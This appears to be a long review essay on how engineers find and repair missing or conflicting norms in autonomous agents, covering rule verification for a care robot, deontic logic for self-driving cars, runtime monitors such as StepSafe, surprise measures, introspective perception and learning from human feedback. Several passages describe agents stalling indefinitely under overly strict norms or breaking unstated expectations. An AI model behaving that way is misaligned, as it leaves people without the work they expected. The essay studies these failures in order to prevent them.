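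*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic checks, implementation and verification to this procedure. The paper applies the procedure to ALMI, a prototype care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency.

One of the robot's rules concerns falls. The robot can detect a person on the floor, call emergency support and find out whether the person assents to the call. Preventing harm is the reason to call, while respect for autonomy, with assent as a proxy, is the reason for an exception. The rules are written in a language designed for lawyers and ethicists to use too. The basic rule is "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes", and the exception forbids the call for four minutes if the person does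 not assent.

Another rule requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later, the robot has to call by minute three but is banned from calling until minute four. An automatic check finds the conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute.

A further check shows that the robot can never call on behalf of an unconscious person, because someone unconscious cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban on calling without assent to responsive people. The robot now also needs to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets an answer.

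Both repairs have drawbacks. The shorter ban protects a conscious person's refusal for only one minute, even when there is no smoke. An exception for fires would have resolved the conflict and kept the longer ban, and the runtime filter that Calinescu and colleagues describe does give the smoke alarm priority. The other repair affects people who nap on the floor, like the woman in Changwon. The original rule would have stopped the robot from calling for help for a sleeping woman, because she had not assented, but now the robot calls an ambulance if its question fails to wake her. Calling an ambulance for a sleeping person is better than ignoring an unconscious one, but it is still a surprise that the original rule did not cause.

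Finally, engineers test a model of the robot against the rule. In Calinescu and colleagues' illustration, the design lets the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. A verification tool produces a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, the robot carries on for three minutes, and it then takes two more to make the call, which is one minute too late. The engineers have to change the design but can keep the norm. The faulty design is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often such tests catch real faults.

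### What the automatic checks look for

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that translates a whole set of SLEEC rules into logic and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any sequence of events can meet a list of conditions. The tool looks for four kinds of problem.

| Problem | What the solver establishes | Example |
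|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Once a certain situation arises, no sequence of events obeys every rule | A fall, a refusal and then a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | No sequence breaks this rule while obeying the others | A social rule about privacy repeats a legal rule about data |
| Insufficiency | Some sequence obeys every rule and still contains something that people want to prevent | The robot dresses someone in front of an open window |
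| Over-restrictiveness | No sequence obeys every rule and also achieves a stated purpose | Help never comes for an unconscious person |

Insufficiency is the closest of these to a missing norm, and it can be hard to notice when an existing rule looks adequate. One of Feng and colleagues' example rules tells the robot to start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. Because the exception names no alternative action, it only cancels the duty. The robot therefore breaks no rule if it dresses the user with the curtains open, even though the exception seems to protect privacy. Once somebody lists that event as a concern, the solver can find it, and the group can add the prohibition it thought it already had.

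In nine case studies, teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers used the tool on 233 rules for systems ranging from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. They found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. The tool highlights the rules responsible for each problem, so people without training in logic can help fix them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a preliminary study of the tool with eight stakeholders. Another tool that Calinescu and colleagues use compares rules two at a time, so it misses conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined.

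The figures are good evidence that competent people write rules that clash. They are much weaker evidence about missing norms, because the solver tests for insufficiency only against listed concerns, and nobody had a complete list of norms to count the omissions against.

### Duties that a design already implies

Designers who have a rulebook or a controller can derive its consequences and see whether anyone objects to them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, used the logic DAU to do this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars. They found the sliding car's duty to make all other drivers give way, as well as an odd consequence for accidents between other people.

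Under RSS, a self-driving car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other vehicles. But a car that brakes again and again can make the driver behind it brake too, until a third car runs into the second. To analyse this, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write [α dstit: φ] for "α deliberately sees to it that φ", which means that α's action guarantees φ and that φ was not bound to happen anyway. Here φ is an accident between two other cars. An agent *refrains* from causing it if it deliberately sees to it that it does not cause it. RSS allows the car not to refrain, which they formalize as refraining from refraining. A theorem of the logic reduces this to

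$$[\alpha\ dstit:\neg[\alpha\ dstit:\neg[\alpha\ dstit:\phi]]]\;\equiv\;[\alpha\ dstit:\phi].$$

Refraining from refraining from an action is the same as doing it, so the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules allow a car to facilitate an accident between others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS needs refinement.

The gap is real but less clear-cut than the proof suggests. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees one, whereas repeated braking normally just makes an accident more likely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas handle this difference by assuming an accident of the right kind. They also leave out two of the six RSS rules as too vague to formalize. One of these requires a car to prevent any accident it can without causing another, and read broadly, it might already cover the case. The vagueness is itself a finding, because engineers cannot check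 a car against a rule that has several readings.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a model checker for DAU and applied it to a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. They tested the natural obligation, which is never to collide. As they expected, it failed in every state except the one where the car has given up trying to enter. In DAU, an agent has only the duties it can fulfil whatever others do, and another driver can always hit the car. The check therefore revealed a gap in the model, which did not represent the other driver.

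They then added a second car, so that a collision happens only if the first car refuses to yield while the second drives aggressively. With a high enough value on yielding, the first car ought to avoid a collision in the next step as it enters. But changing the values had other effects:

- When defensive cruising was the best action, the car lost its permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need.
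- When not yielding became one of the best actions, the car gained permission to drive aggressively and lost the obligation to avoid a collision in the next step.

A designer who sees this before deployment can avoid a repair that replaces one bad surprise with a worse one. The checker helps only if the designer thinks to test the right formula, because it tests only the formulas about obligations that the designer supplies.

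Duties can also lapse over time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that an agent with a duty to ensure something in the next step still has that duty when the step arrives, provided it has acted optimally in the meantime. If it has made a mistake, the duty may lapse, so designers who need the duty to persist have to state it explicitly.

### Comparing behaviour with expectations

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan define exactly when a reward fails because its author had a different robot in mind. They represent an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states:

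$$\sum_{s\in S_e}x^{\pi}(s)\;\;\mathcal{O}\;\;k.$$

Here $x^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often policy π visits state s, with later visits counting for less. $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as = or >, and k is a number. "The rug never gets dirty" means that $x^{\pi}(s)$ summed over the dirty-rug states equals 0, and "the box reaches the kitchen" means that the sum over the states with the box in the kitchen is above 0.

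A reward is *human-sufficient* if, in the world as the person understands it, every policy they think the agent might choose would meet these expectations. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the agent's own model breaks one of them. If the owner believes that the robot lifts boxes, her reward is human-sufficient, because a box carried over the rug leaves it clean. The reward is also misspecified, because the robot actually pushes boxes, and pushing one over the rug dirties it.

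Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward passes both tests. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mixes them up. Any reward that looks right to her makes the agent press the wrong switch. The proof assumes that the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. Designers therefore have a reason to reward outcomes where they can, since rewards for particular steps build in their beliefs about how the agent works.

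The researchers' algorithm works backwards from the reward to the expectations behind it:

1. Using the person's model, find the states that no optimal policy visits, which the person may want the agent to avoid, and those that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals.
2. Using the agent's model, look for a policy that avoids all the former and visits all the latter.
3. If there is none, ask the person about the states that stand in the way.
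4. Remove or confirm those states according to the answers, and try again.

The box robot would ask whether it has to avoid dirtying the rug, because the robot its owner imagines never does. It might also ask whether it may cross the bare floor to go around the rug, which the imagined robot has no reason to do, and whether the box has to pass over the rug. From her answers, it would learn that only the dirt matters.

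In tests on five kinds of grid world, the largest with 144 squares, the algorithm needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task and grid size. It took less than five minutes even on the largest grids, while an older query method solved none of the problems within half an hour. The algorithm is guaranteed to break no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to one true reward, used no questions but broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

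That guarantee depends on giving the algorithm an exact model of what the person believes and having a program that knows the right answers reply to its questions. Real owners can misunderstand a question, and designers don't have an exact model of what an owner believes about robots.

Some of those beliefs may be common to most people. In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) collected expectations that people rarely state because they take them for granted. For example, someone fetching an object from a room with a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told. To find more such expectations, Leahy and Siu drew on research about how infants develop them and about people who do not share them. Their list of 15 includes moving efficiently towards a goal, moving smoothly, and looking at the object one is about to use.

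To add expectations specific to the job, designers would interview experts and also watch them work, because experts often leave out what they do automatically. They would then draw up a table with expectations on one side and the robot's components on the other, and consider each combination. For a self-driving car, the expectation of smooth movement leads to a requirement for the motion-planning software. If the robot has a good reason to violate an expectation, the designers can warn users. For example, a search robot may follow a path that looks aimless but is statistically efficient.

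A table like this might have drawn attention to the empty taxis in Atlanta, which circled a cul-de-sac with no visible goal. It might also flag the repaired box robot, whose detour around the rug looks inefficient to a visitor who doesn't know the reason for it. But Leahy and Siu have not yet tested whether their method reduces the number of design cycles, and they say that their self-driving example revealed nothing new. They also note that several of the expectations on their list may not hold for neurodivergent people, so a designer who treats the list as universal could build an agent that surprises some users.

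### Trying the agent out in simulation

Designers can use a simulator to watch an agent make mistakes without anyone getting hurt, but the simulator may leave out things the agent will meet after deployment. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. More training in that simulator cannot teach the car how to respond to an ambulance. On a real road, it will drive on confidently when an ambulance approaches, because its states do not distinguish an ambulance from other traffic.

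They call a simulator state a *blind spot* if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent:

$$B(s_{sim})=1\quad\text{if}\quad\exists\, s_{real}\mapsto s_{sim}\ \text{ with }\ A\big(s_{real},\pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big)=1.$$

The arrow means that the agent perceives the real state $s_{real}$ as $s_{sim}$. The agent learned the policy $\pi_{sim}$ in simulation. A is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for an acceptable one.

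To find blind spots, the agent needs a limited amount of feedback from someone who can perceive the real situation and who either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task. The search therefore includes a supervised trial in the real world, or in a richer simulation that stands in for it. A single correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but passing through a state many times without correction doesn't prove that it is safe, because a situation that requires a different action, such as an approaching ambulance, may still arise there. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because the person and the agent may choose different actions that are both acceptable, such as turning left or right.

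The method estimates how unreliable the labels are, combines the labels for each state, and trains a classifier to predict the probability of a blind spot in unchecked states. It also compensates for the rarity of blind spots in the data. In two simple games, it predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and agents could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. Corrections were informative throughout, but demonstrations sometimes missed important errors because a competent demonstrator may never enter the situations where the agent goes wrong. In both games, a program simulated the person, so the results do not reflect a human supervisor's lapses of attention.

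The classifier can generalize only if blind spots correlate with features that the agent perceives. Ambulances may meet this condition, since they tend to be large and have distinctive colours. The owner's movable rug does not, because it could lie anywhere along the box's route. Every square on that route is therefore a blind spot under the definition, and the classifier could do no better than have the agent ask for help all the time.

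Simulation can also show what happens when an agent follows its norms too strictly or not strictly enough. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) simulates a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. A human controller can switch the robot between three modes. In safe mode it enters only low-risk locations, in normal mode it also enters medium-risk ones, and in risky mode it ignores the norms. In one scenario, the robot needed 14 actions in safe mode, 12 in normal mode and 7 in risky mode, where it collected the silver first and the gold last.

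In another scenario, the silver lay in a medium-risk location next to the gold. The safe robot collected the gold and then waited indefinitely, because no permitted move would bring it closer to the silver. Whoever wrote the risk rule probably did not intend this, and a short simulation reveals it. Glaze and Inclezan hope that policy makers will use such results to refine their norms, but their evaluation covers only running times and a usability survey of six people, not whether users discovered a bad norm. The modes differ both in the risks they allow and in how strictly the robot obeys, so a designer has to vary these separately to learn which one caused a problem.

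### Features that nobody represented

All these methods depend on a vocabulary that somebody has chosen. SLEEC rules refer to events that the robot can detect and actions that it can take. The DAU checker works with the labels in a model. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the person and the agent describe the world with the same states, or that the person's description is a coarser version of the agent's. The mining simulator contains only locations, risk levels and ores. If the states in the box robot's model don't include dirt, no simulated run can end with a dirty rug, so no question about one comes up.

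People can extend the vocabulary, as Calinescu and colleagues did when they gave the care robot a way to recognise whether someone responds. But the check that prompted this change could expose the problem only because the robot's stated purposes already included helping an unresponsive person. Someone who knew Boston might have warned nuTonomy's engineers about flocks of gulls before the trials began there, but no solver could have identified this problem from a model that didn't include birds.

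## How can a deployed agent notice that its specification is incomplete?

A household robot may detect a scratch on the wall and carry on because its specification does not mark scratches as unwanted. According to Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award*, autonomous agents often do not know when their understanding of the world is incomplete. For example, a robot vacuum may spray water near a power socket because it does not know that this is unacceptable.

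Engineers can still give a running agent some evidence by having a program check whether the agent is breaking a known norm, whether the world departs from the agent's model, or whether the agent is in conditions it handles badly. These checks don't directly measure whether anyone objects to the agent's behavior. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) assigns them to execution-time safety, the layer that must handle risks left unresolved by planning and training.

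### Monitors for norms that somebody wrote down

A runtime monitor receives the agent's states one at a time and keeps track of what a norm still requires. Take the norm ¬*rug* U *kitchen*, which requires the box to stay off the rug until it reaches the kitchen. After every push, the monitor applies one of three rules:

- If the box is in the kitchen, the robot has met the norm and the monitor can stop.
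- If the box is on the rug, the monitor reports a violation.
- Otherwise, the same formula applies to the rest of the run.

A norm with a deadline also needs a counter, and here the monitor can warn before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the robot takes the four-square route over the rug and has to arrive within six pushes, so it can afford two failures. If its first pushes all fail, its chance of arriving on time falls quickly:

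| Failed pushes at the start | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0 |

A monitor that reports a violation only once it is certain gives no warning until the third failure, when the deadline can no longer be met. If it warns as soon as the chance of meeting the deadline drops below one half, the warning comes after two failures. Earlier warnings produce more false alarms, and in this case the box would have arrived on time anyway in 41 per cent of the runs with a warning after two failures.

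Engineers also have to decide what the system should do after a warning. In some aerospace systems, a switch passes control to a simpler controller that engineers trust more. A shield instead blocks the offending action. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor for software agents that checks each proposed action before it is carried out, using the task, the access policy and a limited record of earlier actions. The monitor decides whether the agent should continue, ask or stop, and cites the earliest record that supports the decision so that people can audit it. Asking is useful when the record leaves it unclear whether a norm applies.

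All these monitors depend on a stated norm and on labels such as "rug". Rabiee and Biswas (2023) note in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* that formal monitors of perception software need accurate specifications, which are hard to write for complex algorithms.

### Measuring how far the world departs from the model

An agent can also compare what it observes with what its model predicts. Researchers call a mismatch "surprise" in a purely statistical sense, whether or not anyone objects to what happened. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) names two principal measures. Shannon surprise depends on how improbable an observation x was:

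$$S_{Shannon}(x)=-\log_2 P(x).$$

Bayesian surprise depends on how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different hypotheses h. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the old beliefs to the new ones:

$$S_{Bayes}(x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(h)}.$$

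Suppose the box robot assigns probability 0.9 to a normal floor, on which pushes succeed with probability 0.8, and 0.1 to a sticky floor, on which they succeed with probability 0.2. A push can only succeed or fail. The probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. After a failure, the probability of a sticky floor rises to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31, and the Bayesian surprise is

$$0.69\,\log_2\frac{0.69}{0.9}+0.31\,\log_2\frac{0.31}{0.1}\approx 0.24\text{ bits}.$$

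| Observation | Probability beforehand | Shannon surprise | Probability of a sticky floor afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First push succeeds | 0.74 | 0.43 bits | 0.03 | 0.06 bits |
| First push fails | 0.26 | 1.94 bits | 0.31 | 0.24 bits |
| Second push fails too | 0.38 | 1.38 bits | 0.64 | 0.34 bits |

The second failure is less improbable than the first but changes the robot's beliefs more, since a sticky floor is now the more likely explanation. If the model had contained only the normal floor, each failure would have had a Shannon surprise of 2.32 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because the robot would have had no other hypothesis to consider. Bayesian surprise therefore can't reveal a gap when the model lacks the right alternative, although a long run of failures would still be noticeably improbable.

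Other measures are meant to distinguish bad luck from real change. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) takes into account both how likely the data were and how committed the learner was to its belief. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) compares how well an observation fits a world that has just changed with how well it fits the learner's current beliefs. Robots need a similar distinction for road closures, which are usually temporary and should not permanently alter the map.

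*Mutual Information Surprise* tests whether a system is still learning from new observations, rather than focusing on single anomalies. The test can make the system change how it samples. On synthetic problems and a task that involved mapping changing pollution, this system was more stable and responsive, and predicted more accurately, than systems that used classical surprise measures. The amount of computation also matters, and *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out that for some simple learners, Bayesian surprise reduces to the change in the learner's weights.

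Samin, Walton and Bencomo (2025) applied the idea to networking in *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt*. Their system adapts its behaviour while it runs and has to balance aims such as low cost and high reliability. Designers normally fix in advance how much each adaptation will affect each aim. This system compares those assumed effects with the ones it observes, treats a deviation as a surprise, and adjusts its later decisions to the effects it has learned. This corrects the system's world model but does not change its aims. It also works only for effects that the system measures, so the system would miss an adaptation that bothered people without changing cost or reliability.

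An agent can go further and guess what it has failed to model. *Learning Unknown Event Models*, by Molineaux and Aha, describes an agent, FoolMeTwice, that detects surprises, distinguishes between kinds of surprise and proposes models of the unknown events behind them. In simulation, its plans had significantly lower execution costs once it had learned such models. nuTonomy's cars might have learned how gulls react this way, but they would first have had to creep towards some gulls.

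### Predicting failures of perception

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the interaction between perception and action especially prone to bad surprises, such as a self-driving car swerving dangerously to avoid traffic cones. Introspective perception addresses this by training a second model to predict, from the raw sensor data, when the main perception system will be wrong.

Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, did this for a robot that detects obstacles with a pair of cameras. They obtained the training data without human labels:

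1. The robot carries a depth sensor as well as its cameras.
2. For many points on the floor ahead, the cameras and the depth sensor each give an answer to whether the way is clear.
3. A program compares the answers and labels the matching patch of the image as correct, a false obstacle or a missed obstacle.
4. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the image alone, so other robots can use it without a depth sensor.

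The robot covered more than 1.4 kilometres indoors and outdoors and collected about six million image patches. On separate test runs, the network predicted a significant portion of the failures and their type. Reflections, glare and dark edges at the foot of walls caused the most camera errors. When Rabiee and Biswas kept only the 70 per cent of predictions with the highest confidence, accuracy exceeded 96 per cent, a 6 per cent improvement. For the other 30 per cent, the robot had no reliable prediction and would have to slow down, use another sensor or accept the risk.

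*Introspective Perception* (2016) describes a small drone that flew among trees at 1.5 metres per second while a pilot stood by to prevent crashes. The drone flew significantly further on average between the pilot's interventions when it used a model that predicted vision failures.

In their 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas generalise the method to predict the likely size of an error for any perception algorithm. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor. A robot can also sample its own error by comparing its original estimate of its position with a better estimate of that same position, made a few seconds later with more data. The predictor can fail on scenes unlike its training data, and engineers have to retrain it whenever they change the perception software. Repairing the cameras' obstacle detector could therefore make the error predictions outdated.

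*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) turns perception errors into predictions of failed journeys. It splits the probability of a failure f, given sensor data z, into two parts:

$$p(f\mid z)=\int p(f\mid\phi)\,p(\phi\mid z)\,d\phi.$$

In one method, a robot learns to extract features that signal likely perception errors before it enters a new environment. Once there, it learns how often those features lead to a failed task. It can then plan a route around a shiny floor where it would probably misjudge obstacles. According to UMass Amherst, the method did better than a simpler statistical baseline in several simulated tasks, and the researchers also validated it on a real robot.

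These predictors check whether the robot has perceived the scene correctly. If a flock of gulls blocked the road in front of a car, a depth sensor would confirm the obstacle the cameras detected, and the comparison would record a correct detection even though the car was still stuck.

### Learning when to hand over to a person

People's reactions can reveal problems that no sensor measures. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, define an agent's competence as the best level of autonomy for a situation, given the human help available. Their self-driving car has four levels: the person drives, approves each manoeuvre in advance, supervises and takes over if necessary, or leaves the car alone. The car's planner chooses a level together with each action, using a learned estimate of how the person will respond.

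In one simulation, giving advance approval burdens the person by 2 points and supervising by 1. The system is penalised a further 3 points if the person refuses permission and 10 if the person takes over. If the person objects to a manoeuvre with probability q, the expected total is 2 + 3q for asking first and 1 + 10q for acting under supervision. Counting only these points, asking first is better once q exceeds 1/7. The system starts with no information about q and estimates it from approvals, refusals and overrides. It may also gain access to higher levels of autonomy, under conditions that are stricter where mistakes are more dangerous. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) had introduced the basic model.

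The simulated car drove on a map of the area around Amherst, Massachusetts. On one fixed route, it performed substantially better than a car that did not model its own competence after fewer than 40 feedback signals. Over random routes, it eventually chose the right level of autonomy in every state it could reach. This took about twice as many signals when the simulated person responded consistently only 80 per cent of the time as it did with a more consistent person. The car also learned to avoid places where it would need a lot of help, including downtown Amherst. In a real town, this would move traffic onto other streets, where residents might also object.

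Basich and colleagues' next experiment comes closer to detecting a missing norm. They simulated passengers who cared about features that the car's sensors tracked but its planning model left out. A "conscientious" passenger took over when the car kept someone behind it waiting, and a "cautious" one took over when, for instance, the car tried to overtake in bad weather at night. The planning model treated situations that differed only in these features as the same state, so the passenger's responses in that state looked inconsistent. The basic system responded by handing over full control in a large share of its states, including many where the passenger would have been happy to let it drive.

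An improved version searched for a feature that would explain the inconsistency. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) had also explored this approach. When the car had to overtake a parked obstacle, fewer than 50 signals were enough for this version to reach the right level in all or nearly all the states it visited, for each of three simulated passengers. In the town, it added only features that the passengers used.

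The car doesn't need to know why a passenger objects. Basich and colleagues see this as an advantage because the car can act on human knowledge that its model cannot represent, such as a warning about black ice. But the improved version still chooses from features that the car already tracks. The passengers were also simulated, using programs with fixed rules and some random noise. The method also requires someone to be there to object. The empty taxis in Atlanta had no passenger who could have taken over, and the people they annoyed were outside on the pavement. A later extension of the model adds remote operators whose availability varies with demand, weather and time of day.

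### Combining several warnings

An agent may receive a warning from a monitor, an improbable observation and a prediction that its cameras are unreliable, all at the same time. *Metareasoning*, or reasoning about one's own decision-making, is one way to combine these signals. It also covers failures that no single component explains. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* describes how path planners that are perfect in theory sometimes fail once they interact with mapping and perception software.

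In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues run a main decision process for the normal task alongside exception handlers, each built for a particular kind of trouble. The system maintains probabilities for what may have gone wrong and uses them to decide whether to carry on or give a handler control. They applied the design to self-driving, in simulation and on a prototype car.

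A later design from the same group doesn't wait for an exception. Several safety processes run beside the task, each responsible for one concern. Each process rates the possible next actions, and a conflict resolver chooses among them. The box robot could have one process for dirt and another for noise near the sleeping baby:

| Next action | Dirt | Noise | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box across the rug | 3 | 0 | None |
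| Push it past the baby's room | 0 | 2 | Small delay |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | No progress |

In this made-up case, a resolver that always minimizes the worst rating makes the robot wait, perhaps forever, like the mining robot in safe mode. To get the box delivered, the designers have to specify how much risk they will accept for how much progress. Keeping the processes separate makes that choice visible and lets engineers add a concern without rebuilding the task. But they have to know about the concern first, because no process will rate actions for scratches until someone writes one.

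In more recent work, agents learn how much computation to use for each decision. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained agents to choose when, where and how to reason while they act, and their method beat several baselines on two families of problems. This could make elaborate checks practical in the few situations that need them, although the agents were learning to make better decisions as measured by their existing reward.

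### False alarms and missed surprises

Every one of these detectors needs a threshold. If p is the probability that something is wrong, a warning is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{miss}>(1-p)\,C_{false},$$

where $C_{miss}$ is the cost of missing a real problem and $C_{false}$ is the cost of a needless interruption. If a miss is nine times as costly, the agent should warn whenever p exceeds 0.1.

When real surprises are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in a thousand is a real surprise, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary situations. In a thousand situations it will give about 51 warnings, of which only one is likely to be real. A supervisor may well start to dismiss them all. For a mild side effect such as a dirty rug, it would be better to accept some misses, since the owner will notice the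 dirt sooner or later. If the harm is irreversible, fifty needless stops may be acceptable.

To use the formula, designers must be able to estimate how much harm a miss would cause. They can do this for a collision, but not for a side effect they didn't foresee. Their failure to foresee it left the gap in the specification, and also makes it hard to choose a sensible threshold for detecting that gap.

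### Why an improbable event need not be an unwanted one

Lowering the threshold for statistical surprise does not solve this problem. Suppose the box robot's model includes dirt and correctly predicts that a box will soil the rug. The event then has probability 1 and a Shannon surprise of 0 bits, although the owner is upset. Five failed pushes in a row have probability 0.00032 and a surprise of 11.6 bits, but the box stays where it is and nobody minds. To flag the soiled rug, the threshold would have to be 0 bits, and the robot would then report everything it saw.

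Learning can even weaken the signal. The first time a box soils the rug, a robot with a poor model may register an improbable event. After a hundred deliveries, it will predict the dirt, so the statistical surprise will disappear even though the owner still objects. This kind of detection therefore works poorly for harmful routines, such as the taxis' circuits of the cul-de-sac, and better when the harm comes from something new, such as a flock of gulls.

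*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) treats potential regret and surprise as separate signals in a method for high-stakes settings such as elderly care. The agent may act on routine only if a score for potential regret is below a threshold and the environment has produced no surprise. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent must deliberate and consider safer options, however normal its surroundings look. This covers harmful routines that the engineers anticipated, but they identify the regret-prone situations and set the thresholds before deployment, so the score will probably omit any norm they overlooked.

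An agent needs evidence about people to detect an overlooked norm. If its model predicts how the owner normally behaves, her running for a cloth is improbable even when the dirt was not, so the agent can detect her objection to its behaviour as a statistical surprise. Competence-aware systems already use approvals and overrides this way. According to Oregon State's account of her new project on introspective autonomy, Saisubramanian wants robots to learn from indirect signals as well, so that they need users' help less often. She also warns that people have habits that robots should not copy. For example, a robot shouldn't conclude that every task starts with a cup of coffee because someone needs coffee in the morning to function.

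## What should the agent ask people, and what can it learn from their answers?

When the owner of the box robot runs for a cloth, the robot may detect that she objects to something. It still doesn't know whether she minds the dirt, the box or the noise, how much she minds, or whether she would mind the same thing in another room. It has to ask her, but she will answer only a limited number of questions. The form of the questions matters as much as the number, because the robot can draw a false conclusion from a truthful answer.

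### From an answer to a penalty

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) turns feedback into a penalty function. The agent collects judgements of its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has judged, and plans again with the predicted penalties. The task reward stays separate, so wrong answers cannot change it.

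Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the two parts in a weighted sum, which in terms of rewards is

$$R=\theta_1 R_T-\theta_2\hat R_N.$$

Here $R_T$ is the task reward for an action in a given state, $\hat R_N$ is the learned penalty for that action, and the designers choose the weights θ. In the experiments, the penalty is 0 for a harmless action, 5 for one with a mild side effect, and 10 for one with a severe side effect. A penalty of 10 would be enough to keep the box robot off the rug.

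The model predicts penalties from a few features of each state rather than its exact location. In a box-pushing test similar to the rug example, Saisubramanian and colleagues used two features: whether the agent is pushing a box, and what kind of surface it is on. The agent can then apply a complaint about one square of rug to every square, even if the owner moves the rug. This works only if the agent can sense the surface. When the researchers removed that feature, the judgements could conflict, and the agent became worse at avoiding damage.

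### False conclusions from truthful answers

Anand and Saisubramanian consider seven formats for feedback.

| Format | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves or rejects actions that the robot proposes | Every rejected action does severe damage |
| Annotated approval | Also rates the damage from each rejected action | The damage is as bad as the person says |
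| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces a bad action with a better one | Every action except the replacement is unacceptable there |
| Annotated correction | Also rates the damage from the robot's mistake | The mistake is as bad as the person says |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen action is acceptable and the other is not |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action in each state | The robot's own choice is unacceptable wherever it differs |
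| Gaze | Lets the robot track their eyes | Actions that lead where the person looks are acceptable |

Some of these conclusions are wrong even if the person makes no mistake. When both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random, and the robot labels the other as harmful. After a correction, it rules out every action except the one the person happened to suggest. CRESTE, a navigation system described below, avoids this by having people mark the bad options themselves.

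Saisubramanian and colleagues measured how such biases affect learning, using simulated feedback in box-pushing and driving problems on 15-by-15 grids. Corrections needed the fewest answers but require someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations are less work, but they leave the same gaps as they do in the search for blind spots. Adding more demonstrations did not always reduce the damage.

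Approval depends on how strict the user is. A lenient user who rejects only severe damage never teaches the robot to avoid mild damage. A strict user rejects both, so the robot cannot learn which is worse. This doesn't matter when the robot can avoid all damage, but strict approval worked less well when some damage was unavoidable and the robot had to choose the milder kind. Two honest users can therefore train a robot to behave differently, so revising a norm includes deciding whose answers count.

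Another problem is that few owners would answer hundreds of questions about where a robot may push a box. With random questions or strict approval, the simulated agents caused much less damage after 500 answers, and the experiments allowed up to 7,000.

### Choosing where and how to ask

*Adaptive feedback selection*, Anand and Saisubramanian's method, chooses both the states to ask about and the format of the questions. It first groups states with similar features, because side effects usually depend on those features. In one test, a robot has to cross a room without breaking vases. Breaking a vase is a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The states form three clusters: squares without a vase, squares with a vase on a hard floor, and squares with a vase on a carpet.

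After each round t, the method compares the labels in the feedback collected so far, $p^t$, with the labels that the robot's model predicted before that round, $q^{t-1}$. The gap for cluster k is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the states $\Omega_k$ that the robot has just asked about:

$$IG(k)=\frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s\in\Omega_k}D_{KL}\big(p^t\,\|\,q^{t-1}\big).$$

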